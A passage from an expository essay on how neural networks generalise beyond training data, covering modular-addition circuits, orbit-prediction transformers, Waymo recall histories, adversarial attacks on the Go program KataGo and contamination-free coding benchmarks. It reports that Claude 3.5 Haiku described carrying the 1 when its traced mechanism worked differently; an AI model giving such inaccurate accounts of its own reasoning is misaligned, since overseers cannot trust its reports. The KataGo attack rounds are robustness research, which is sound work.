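Nanda and colleagues then worked out the network's method from its weights. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It combines two numbers using the identities

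cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. It can add numbers by adding angles because angles wrap round after a full turn, just as the numbers do.

When the same method is used for 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. 5 is at 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 is at 205.7°, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give the sum a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which correspond to 102.9°, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and all the others score below zero.

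With all 113 numbers on a single circle, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each circle gives high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the five scores makes the right answer stand out.

To check that the network used these circles, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the predictions slightly worse.

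The same kind of intervention showed what happened before the jump. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its test accuracy hardly moved, but removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs, so it was coming to rely on the circles. The memorised solution then faded and test accuracy jumped. The probable cause was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so favours the circles, because they need smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never made the jump. With enough training pairs, test accuracy rose without the delay.

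This network meets the first two conditions, but the experiments didn't test whether it could handle a change in the process. It probably couldn't, because its angles depend on the modulus, 113, and addition modulo 97 would require different ones. The unseen pairs also contained only numbers seen in training, so the network showed compositional generalisation but not a general ability to do arithmetic.

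Other networks may solve the same problem differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a different mechanism for modular addition.

A rule can also be present but hard to recognise. Networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a less orderly method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that this apparent mixture came from analysing the networks with a tool suited to addition. The networks were using exponents to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying 6 by 4 then means adding their exponents, 3 and 4, to get 7. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁷ equals 3¹, and the answer is 3.

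### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to many problems that don't involve ellipses. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

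Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position in each sequence. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then applied what they call an inductive bias probe. They trained the model further on a small dataset in which the right answer depended only on the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They recorded its answers on other inputs, and repeated this with 100 such datasets. A model that sorts its inputs by Newtonian state should give similar answers for similar states, whichever dataset it was further trained on. This model often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

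They also trained the model to output the strength of the force, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems.

| Source of the force values | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Model, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Model, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
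| Model, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Model, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Model, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. When a simple predictor received the true state instead of the sequence of positions, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples, so the force data were sufficient to recover the law. The model's force predictions clearly don't follow Newton's law. It is less certain that the model contains five separate laws, because a formula search can return almost anything when the predictions are inaccurate.

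Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such models instead learn what they need for their training task. Networks trained on game records chose a legal move more than 99% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained one of them further to output the board, it often got pieces wrong, yet the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had kept enough of the board to predict legal moves. Training on game records still helped with other tasks. A transformer trained this way learned to tell which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same architecture without that training.

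Vafa and colleagues also gave three large language models from 2025 a planet's positions and a few of the forces on it, without labelling the forces as such. Most of the models' estimates of the remaining forces were poor, but the test was small and provides little evidence about current models.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model had failed partly because of how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate symbol, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these symbols with an R² of only 0.86. The model therefore lacked an accurate representation of space from which to get the distances needed to calculate forces.

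Liu and colleagues simplified the task to one planet per system and gave the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the training inputs so that the model would learn to recover from its own small errors. Probes still recovered the ellipse better than the force when the model was given the previous 100 positions, with an R² of 0.998 for the ellipse's dimensions and about 0.9 for the force. When the model was given only the last two positions, R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

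Two positions are enough for Newton's method. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

and the acceleration depends only on the planet's current position. However, the models that could see more positions, and so fitted ellipses, predicted orbits more accurately. Anyone who had chosen between the models by accuracy would have rejected the one that computed forces.

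An ellipse correctly describes the orbit of one planet around one sun, but if a second sun were added, only the law of force would still hold. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based model to cope better with such changes, but they didn't test this. Their probes show that the force is present in the model's internal numbers, but not that the model uses it. They also chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations, which a researcher studying an unknown process would not know.

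Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the original orbit experiments, still thinks AI models can't infer general laws from sparse data, according to a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*).

### How language models add

Large language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and researchers have found both general and narrow rules inside them. Vafa and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues, who describe "bags of heuristics", collections of partial rules with no single algorithm behind them.

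In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the approximate size of the sum, another encoded the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and together they produced 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that several smaller models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles like those in the modular addition network with a straight line for size.

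Some of these parts, such as the rule about 6 and 9, work for numbers of any length. But an approximate size and a last digit determine the answer only when the numbers are short. For two ten-digit numbers, they would leave most of the middle digits undetermined, so a model that relied on them alone would fail on longer sums.

### What adapting to change requires

Tests on altered processes are rare, but a mathematical result gives a reason to value them. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent can adapt well to a rich enough set of changes only if it has learned an approximate causal model. A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others and with what probabilities.

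The theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision whose value depends on several variables. The agent's regret is how much worse its decision is than the best possible one. The changes are interventions that alter how a variable is determined, for example by fixing its value, and random mixtures of such interventions. If the agent's regret is at most δ under all these mixtures, someone who sees only its decisions can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect the outcome. The model's errors shrink to zero as δ does.

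The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the penalty is 1 for carrying an umbrella and 4 for getting wet, so the umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 25%. The agent is told that a machine will make it rain with probability q, and that otherwise the weather will be left alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p. An agent that starts carrying the umbrella at q = 6.25% must be acting as if p were 20%, because 0.0625 + 0.9375 × 0.2 = 0.25. Similar experiments on other variables show how they affect one another.

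The theorem assumes that the agent knows about each change and that its decision doesn't influence the variables that determine the outcome, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't influence the rain. The best decision must also differ between changes, because otherwise an agent could do well by always doing the same thing. The result holds for almost all environments that meet these conditions, and the exceptions depend on exact numerical coincidences.

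These conditions limit what the theorem implies about real models. No experiment covers all mixtures of interventions, so good results on a few shifts don't establish that a model has learned the causes. The causal model may also be implicit in the agent's decisions, with no part of the network that a probe could identify as the state. The theorem doesn't address whether training will produce such an agent, but it does imply that an agent without an adequate causal model must do badly under some of the changes.

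### Rules and exceptions in the same network

A network that has memorised some answers may still have learned the rule. English speakers form "jumped" by a rule and remember "went" as an exception. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) works out when a learner can both learn a rule and memorise exceptions.

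In their model, each input x is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label is given by a rule, the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. With probability ε, its label is +1 or −1 at random, and the learner can only memorise it. The learner isn't told which labels are random. It succeeds if it reproduces the random labels it has seen and also applies the rule to new inputs.

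A learner that can only compute a weighted sum of the inputs can't do both well, because changing the weights to fit an exception also changes its answers everywhere else. More flexible learners can. One of those in the analysis compares a new input with each training input using the similarity function

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where ρ is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If two inputs have ρ = 0.01, the first term is 1% of its maximum but the second is only 0.01%. The second term can therefore correct the answer for one training example while hardly affecting any other input. The first term spreads information more widely, so it can carry the rule.

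With 10% random labels and squared-error loss, the best ratio of μ₁ to μ⋆ is about 1.03. At that ratio the learner remembers every exception and also applies the rule as well as any learner of this type can. With about 2.2 examples per input dimension, its error rate on new cases is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. Once data is plentiful, a hundred times as many examples reduce the learner's error by only a factor of 10, but would reduce that of the best possible method by a factor of 100.

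Farné and colleagues also trained image networks on 6,144 pictures, in which cats and dogs had their proper labels and 1,228 cars had random ones. They then adjusted only the last layer of each network to find the version that best classified new cats and dogs. With random, untrained features, that version failed to reproduce many of the car labels. With the features that a four-layer network had learned, it reproduced all of them. This was an easier test than irregular verbs, though, because the exceptions were all cars and looked nothing like the animals. The experiment shows that memorising and generalising are compatible, but it doesn't test the rule under a shift, because the new cats and dogs came from the same collection as the old ones.

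### Building in structure to extend the range

Researchers who know something about the form of a generative structure can build that knowledge into the network. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) does this for dynamical systems, whose state changes over time according to fixed equations. Many such systems have a tipping point, where a small change in a control parameter produces a different kind of behaviour. The Lorenz system, a simplified model of atmospheric convection, can settle into a steady state when its control parameter is low but becomes chaotic above about 24.74. The task is to predict the chaos after training only on the steady behaviour.

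Existing methods train one network on many versions of a system. Each version has its own value of a feature l, and the network's weights are

θ = θ_c + l · θ_v

where θ_c and θ_v are the same for all versions. After training, l often tracks the control parameter, so moving l beyond its training range should give the behaviour there. Trede and colleagues identified two reasons why this fails. First, l can affect every weight, while a real control parameter usually affects only a few interactions between variables. Training leaves some of the unwanted effects undetermined, and they grow in proportion to l outside the range. Second, l has to control both the location of a steady state and how quickly the system approaches or leaves it, although these often vary independently in real systems.

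To fix the first problem, they limited how the weights could depend on l and penalised unnecessary dependence. On the Lorenz system, the ordinary and altered networks did about equally well within the training range. Beyond it, the ordinary network failed at the transition to chaos, while the altered one reproduced the true behaviour far past that point. To fix the second problem, they split l into two features, one for location and one for speed. Networks trained only on steady behaviour of the Selkov oscillator then predicted both the start of oscillations and the later return to a steady state. Using two features without separate roles didn't have the same effect.

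A third problem affects networks that advance in fixed time steps. Take the equation dx/dt = −px. Over a step of length Δt, the true system multiplies x by e^(−pΔt), but a network whose weights depend linearly on p can at best match the first-order approximation, 1 − pΔt. The error in this factor is about ½(pΔt)². With Δt = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.02, the network is reliable only up to about p = 2.

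For systems with several variables, Trede and colleagues derived the corresponding condition

½ · ‖(Ĵ₀ − I + l · Ĵ₁)²‖ ≤ tolerance

Here Ĵ₀ + l · Ĵ₁ is a table of how strongly each variable at one step affects each variable at the next in the trained network, and I is the table for a system in which nothing changes. Researchers can calculate the left-hand side from the network without any data from the new range. However, the condition covers only this source of error and assumes that the network has learned the simpler effects correctly. The other two remedies assume that the control parameter enters the real system's equations in a simple way and affects few interactions.

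*Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) reports useful extrapolation in all its case studies of physical systems, but also failures where the behaviour changed qualitatively, as at a tipping point. Its theory guarantees that there is only one correct mapping from the system's underlying factors to its behaviour within the training range, but does not establish how far beyond that range the mapping stays valid.

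## Fixing failures one case at a time

Researchers can build a generative structure into a network only if they already know its general form. Developers of large systems usually don't, so they wait for failures and patch each one by adding data or rules. Patching can make a system very reliable on the cases its developers have seen. Its effect on other cases depends on whether a patch fixes only the failure that prompted it.

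### The patching loop

Developers patch a model in rounds, each starting when they observe a new failure. They collect or synthesise similar cases, retrain the model on them or add a rule, check for regressions (cases the model used to handle correctly but no longer does), and release the new version.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, went through such a round in autumn 2025. Waymo gave its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. The cars had long had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed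 how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. On 30 October, a safety committee approved a repair outside the normal release schedule. Waymo validated the repair and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

The original fault was itself a regression, because an update to one part of the system had made an older feature misfire. Checking for regressions is hard because developers can only test the cases they have thought to collect. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of repairs. With 1,000 added rules, 499,500 pairs could interfere with each other. Retraining avoids adding separate rules, but all the examples share the same weights, so correcting one answer can alter others. Sharing weights can also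 help, since a new example may correct similar cases that nobody collected.

### How much each repair buys

Suppose a system has a million kinds of failure, and the frequency of each is proportional to 1/rank. The second most common kind then occurs half as often as the first, and the thousandth occurs a thousandth as often. If each repair fixes exactly one kind, then fixing the K most common kinds out of N removes the share

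H(K) / H(N), where H(K) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K ≈ ln K + 0.577

For a million kinds, H(N) is about 14.4. Multiplying K by ten adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the numerator, so each tenfold increase in effort removes another 16% of the original failures.

| Kinds fixed | Share of failures removed | How often the last kind fixed occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | Once in 14,400 original failures |
| 10,000 | 68% | Once in 144,000 |
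| 100,000 | 84% | Once in 1.4 million |

Removing 99% of failures would take about 866,000 repairs. Rare kinds of failure are also harder to find. The 100,000th most common kind would first appear, on average, after enough use to cause 1.4 million failures in the original system.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumed frequencies. If the frequencies were proportional to 1/rank² instead, fixing the 1,000 most common kinds would remove 99.94% of failures, and patching would work very well. Developers mostly see the common kinds, so early on they may not be able to tell which of these situations they are in.

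The calculation also assumes that the kinds of failure have nothing in common. Suppose instead that all the failures come from combinations of ten conditions, such as rain, darkness or a blocked lane, each of which can be present or absent. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A developer who treats each combination separately has about a thousand repairs to make, but if the conditions don't interact, a system that learns to handle each condition needs to learn only ten things. If every pair of conditions also needs its own treatment, there are 45 more things to learn, for a total of 55.

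Even if the world has only a few causes, the network still has to learn them. If it stores each combination separately instead, it has a long list of failures. Go is a good test of this because its rules are few and exact.

### Repairing Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It chooses each move by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the size of the search in visits, and with 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

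In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It first tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the second program was ahead on points. This strategy won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result.

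That stopped the passing trick, so they repeated the attack on the patched program. The new attacker led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it all, because KataGo didn't detect the danger in time. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attacker wasn't good at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it.

KataGo's developer next tried to fix the weakness by changing the program's training data. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo then defended well against the original attacker. But training the attacker further produced new ways to win. The developer added positions from two of these new attacks in February 2024, and another variant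 beat the network released that May.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and repair themselves. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the repaired KataGo.

| Repaired program | New attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | Cyclic | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Cyclic positions added, May 2023 | Cyclic variant | 47% | 4,096 |
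| More such training, December 2023 | Another cyclic variant | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same December 2023 program | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Positions from both December attacks added, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of repair | Ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |

During the nine rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and the repaired versions also beat the attackers from earlier rounds. These defences didn't extend reliably to new variants of the attack, even though people find the variants about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo still doesn't properly represent ring-shaped groups, a concept that amateurs learn easily.

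To test whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, the researchers also trained a Go program with a transformer. It lost 78% of games to a cyclic attack at 65,536 visits. That leaves self-play training as a likely cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits rings of stones. But the experiment doesn't rule out a weakness of deep learning in general.

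The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. At 4,096 visits, the original cyclic attacker had won 97% of games against the unrepaired program, while a new attacker trained against the final program from the nine rounds won only 4%. At 512 visits, the new attacker still won 81%. Attackers are also an unusually harsh test, because rare failures are much more dangerous when somebody is looking for them. The positions they exploit are so rare in ordinary play that they hardly affect KataGo's results, but an attacker can produce one in every game.

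### Whether repairs to driverless cars held

Driverless taxis encounter a great many situations, although nobody deliberately searches for their failures. In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The repair for school buses didn't end the violations. According to School Bus Fleet, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the repair yet, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. That doesn't explain the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete.

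That proves the repair was incomplete, but not that it was useless. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair, and the inquiry opened about 50 weeks after it. At a constant weekly rate, about 85% of incidents would have come after the repair. If the true share was 60%, the weekly rate fell by nearly three quarters. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because the regulator has kept the totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The same article quotes Waymo as saying that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

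At least one later violation had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was loading children. The software had correctly stopped the car and detected its own uncertainty, so more training examples of school buses might not have prevented this violation.

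Repairs for closed freeway lanes have a clearer record. In mid-April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones, and on 18 May seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to American Bazaar (2026). Waymo suspended freeway driving the next day. Its repair, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave these zones higher priority relative to other hazards and slowed the cars when they detected that they might be in one. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

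The cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November, and the company paused it in its other markets. The state regulator noted that the problem had persisted despite the earlier corrective steps, according to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026). A new recall covered all 4,488 Waymo vehicles, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

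This last remedy changes the distribution of cases instead of the model. A car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. Similarly, after its cars drove into standing water, Waymo tightened the weather limits on their operation and updated their maps as an interim measure, according to NHTSA. Narrowing the conditions of use can be a sensible way to prevent harm, but it doesn't improve out-of-distribution generalisation.

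These cases are also only indirect evidence about neural networks. The school-bus report doesn't specify whether the engineers retrained a network or changed a rule, or how much of the validation used simulation. The faults involved predictions about other road users, priorities between hazards and, in January, a human assistant. The freeway record is still a reason for caution about patching in general, because Waymo aimed its repair at construction zones as a class, not just at the roads where the cars had failed, and the cars still failed in new construction zones.

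### When the remaining tail is small enough

Patching can be worthwhile even if it doesn't remove every failure. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers cites alongside the recalls. If that figure is right, a system with a long list of unrepaired failures can still be much safer than the drivers it replaces. Waymo's taxis also work in a bounded domain, because the company chooses which streets and weather they drive in, and it can update its whole fleet within weeks.

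However, failures can be concentrated on particular groups of people even when the average rate is low. California's regulator acted because the freeway incidents endangered people working in construction zones, and a low crash rate across the whole city does little to protect them. Whether the remaining rare failures are acceptable depends on who bears the risk as well as on its total size. It also depends on limiting where the cars drive, since expanding to freeways or to cities with snow introduces new kinds of failure.

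### From many patches to a general rule

Experiments with small transformers suggest that, with enough variety in its training tasks, a network can stop relying on the particular tasks it has seen and learn a method that also works on new ones. The long-tail calculation may therefore be wrong to assume that the thousandth repair teaches a model no more than the first.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) studied this with simple prediction tasks. Each task has a hidden list of weights w. The transformer receives several inputs x with noisy answers y ≈ w · x, and has to predict the answer for another input. If training used only M different tasks, the best strategy for those tasks is to remember all M lists of weights and average them according to how well each fits the examples:

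ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ (y − wᵢ · x)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, the inner sum runs over the examples, and the pᵢ add up to 1.

This strategy fails on new tasks. Suppose x is a single number and the only weights in training were 1 and 3. The transformer receives the examples (1, 5) and (2, 10), generated with a weight of 5. The squared errors add up to 80 for a weight of 1 and 20 for a weight of 3, so with little noise the strategy estimates the weight as 3. For x = 3 it predicts 9, but the right answer is 15. A general method such as ridge regression, which fits a line and pulls its slope slightly towards zero, works for any weight. With σ² = 0.25 and the standard strength of pull, it predicts about 14.3.

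With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved much like the first strategy and couldn't solve new tasks. Above a threshold, which was about 2,900 tasks for a small transformer, they learned much like one trained on an unlimited supply of tasks and could solve new ones. Training for four times as long changed this pattern little, so the variety of tasks mattered more than training time. The change was abrupt, so a researcher who had tried 10, 20 and 40 tasks might have concluded that adding tasks would never help.

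This is the best argument for continuing to patch, because a general repair could follow a long run of narrow ones. It may also explain why the repairs to KataGo were disappointing, since nine rounds produced few distinct attacks, most of them variants of one idea. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. The obstacle was that finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

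The threshold result is a limited guide to patching because all the tasks had the same form and the new ones differed only in their weights, so one general method covered the whole family. Real failures don't come from a known family, and nobody can say in advance how many would be enough or whether a threshold exists. Developers also collect the failures they notice, which may resemble each other far more than they resemble the failures still to come.

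### Testing a repair on failures nobody collected

Developers can find out which situation they are in by checking whether a repair also fixes failures that weren't used to make it. They can sort the known failures into groups by suspected cause, set some groups aside, and patch the system using only the rest. If the system still fails on the groups they set aside, the repair was local and the long-tail arithmetic applies. If it now handles many of those failures, it has probably learned something the groups have in common.

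The groups matter because a random sample of failures would include near copies of the ones used in the repair. A drop in total failures is weaker evidence, because fixing the most common kinds lowers the total even if the fixes don't help with other kinds. The test also has to include ordinary cases, because a car that stays still whenever it is uncertain would pass every test about stopping. Similarly, suspending freeway driving prevents every freeway failure, including ones nobody has seen.

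Waymo's second recall in November 2026 may be an example of a repair that didn't carry over to a similar situation. Rivers describes how the recalled cars failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. A year earlier, Waymo had repaired cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on too soon. The two faults may have had different causes in the software, but a driver who had properly learned to wait for permission to move would have avoided both.

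## Testing language models on material they cannot have read

A developer who tests a repair on failures kept out of training has to know what the training data contained. Outsiders usually can't know this about a large language model, so they can't rule out that it answered a test question correctly because it remembered the question from training. This possible contamination makes ordinary benchmarks weak evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar cases. Researchers have tried to avoid contamination by using altered or rare material, controlling all the training data, and training models only on old text.

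### What contamination does to a score

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions and has also memorised the answers to a random 30% of the full set. It scores 30% + 0.6 × 70% = 72%. A model that can solve 72% of the questions and has memorised none of the answers gets the same score. On new questions of the same kind, however, the first model would drop to 60% while the second would stay at 72%.

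Testing a model on newly written questions can show whether it had memorised the answers to old ones. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a study in which some models scored up to 8% lower on new school mathematics problems than on the well-known GSM8k collection. It also cites a study in which reordering the options in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, reduced accuracy by up to 13%. The second result is harder to interpret, because a model could lose accuracy if it had memorised that the answer is C or if it generally favours the first option.

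Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, turned school mathematics problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Models' accuracy fell, and it fell much further when the problems contained an irrelevant remark. One problem included the remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five from the total.

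This result is now mainly of historical interest. 张 mentions that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Although this didn't test sensitivity to wording, it makes it unlikely that the leading models still have serious trouble when a name is changed in a school problem. The method also becomes less useful once a template is public, because a developer can generate thousands of variations and train on them, making the altered questions as familiar as the originals.

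Benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench test a model only on programming problems published after its training cutoff. This rules out exact copies, but a new problem may closely resemble an old one.

### Programs in obscure languages

EsoLang-Bench tests models on writing programs in five languages that hardly anyone uses. Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 public code repositories on GitHub labelled with Python, 2,028 with Brainfuck and 11 with Shakespeare. Developers also have no commercial reason to train models on these five languages. All five are Turing-complete, so any computation possible in Python is also possible in them.

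Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character, which operate on a row of memory cells. In Python, `a + b` adds two numbers. In Brainfuck, `[->+<]` adds the numbers in two neighbouring cells. It subtracts 1 from the first cell, moves right, adds 1 to the second, moves back, and repeats until the first cell is zero. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a two-dimensional grid. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning. A Shakespeare program is written as dialogue in a play, and Unlambda builds every program from a few basic functions.

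The benchmark has 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. A program counts as a solution only if it gives exactly the right output in all six tests. Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5, and put the language's documentation in each prompt.

The best of these models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. GPT-5.4 achieved the highest score in any of the obscure languages, solving 9 of 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 when it had up to five attempts and saw the error messages from each one. No model solved any problem above the easiest level in these languages. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

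The type of error depended on the language. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs mostly followed the grammar but often did the wrong thing, for example by moving to the wrong memory cell. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its programs failed before they started running. Its Whitespace programs often included visible characters, which the benchmark's interpreter rejected.

A few months later, some of the same researchers showed that these scores depended heavily on the test conditions. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models work as agents that could edit files, run their programs as often as they liked and keep their work from one problem to the next. Each agent could submit up to three solutions per problem. The researchers left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly.

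| Language | Public repositories | GPT-5.4, one attempt | GPT-5.4, five attempts with error messages | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck directly. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program that failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. Python let the agent name each memory cell and reuse code, so it no longer had to track the cells by hand. The instructions did not suggest this method.

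When the researchers forbade the agents from writing programs that generate other programs, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score dropped from 79 problems out of 80 to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 64 to 27. The agents had therefore succeeded largely by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. This is a legitimate way to generalise, and human programmers routinely use compilers that do the same job. GPT-5.4's restricted score of 29 was still well above the 5 problems it solved when it had only five attempts, so unlimited practice helped too.

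Weaker agents didn't benefit from a written description of the strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. It solved 64 when given a small Python library for generating Brainfuck, which contained no solutions to the problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7 with the same library.

The results also show that models with similar scores on a familiar benchmark may perform very differently in obscure languages. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 scored 78.2% and 76.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix faults in popular Python projects, but averaged 99.7% and 11.3% across the four obscure languages.

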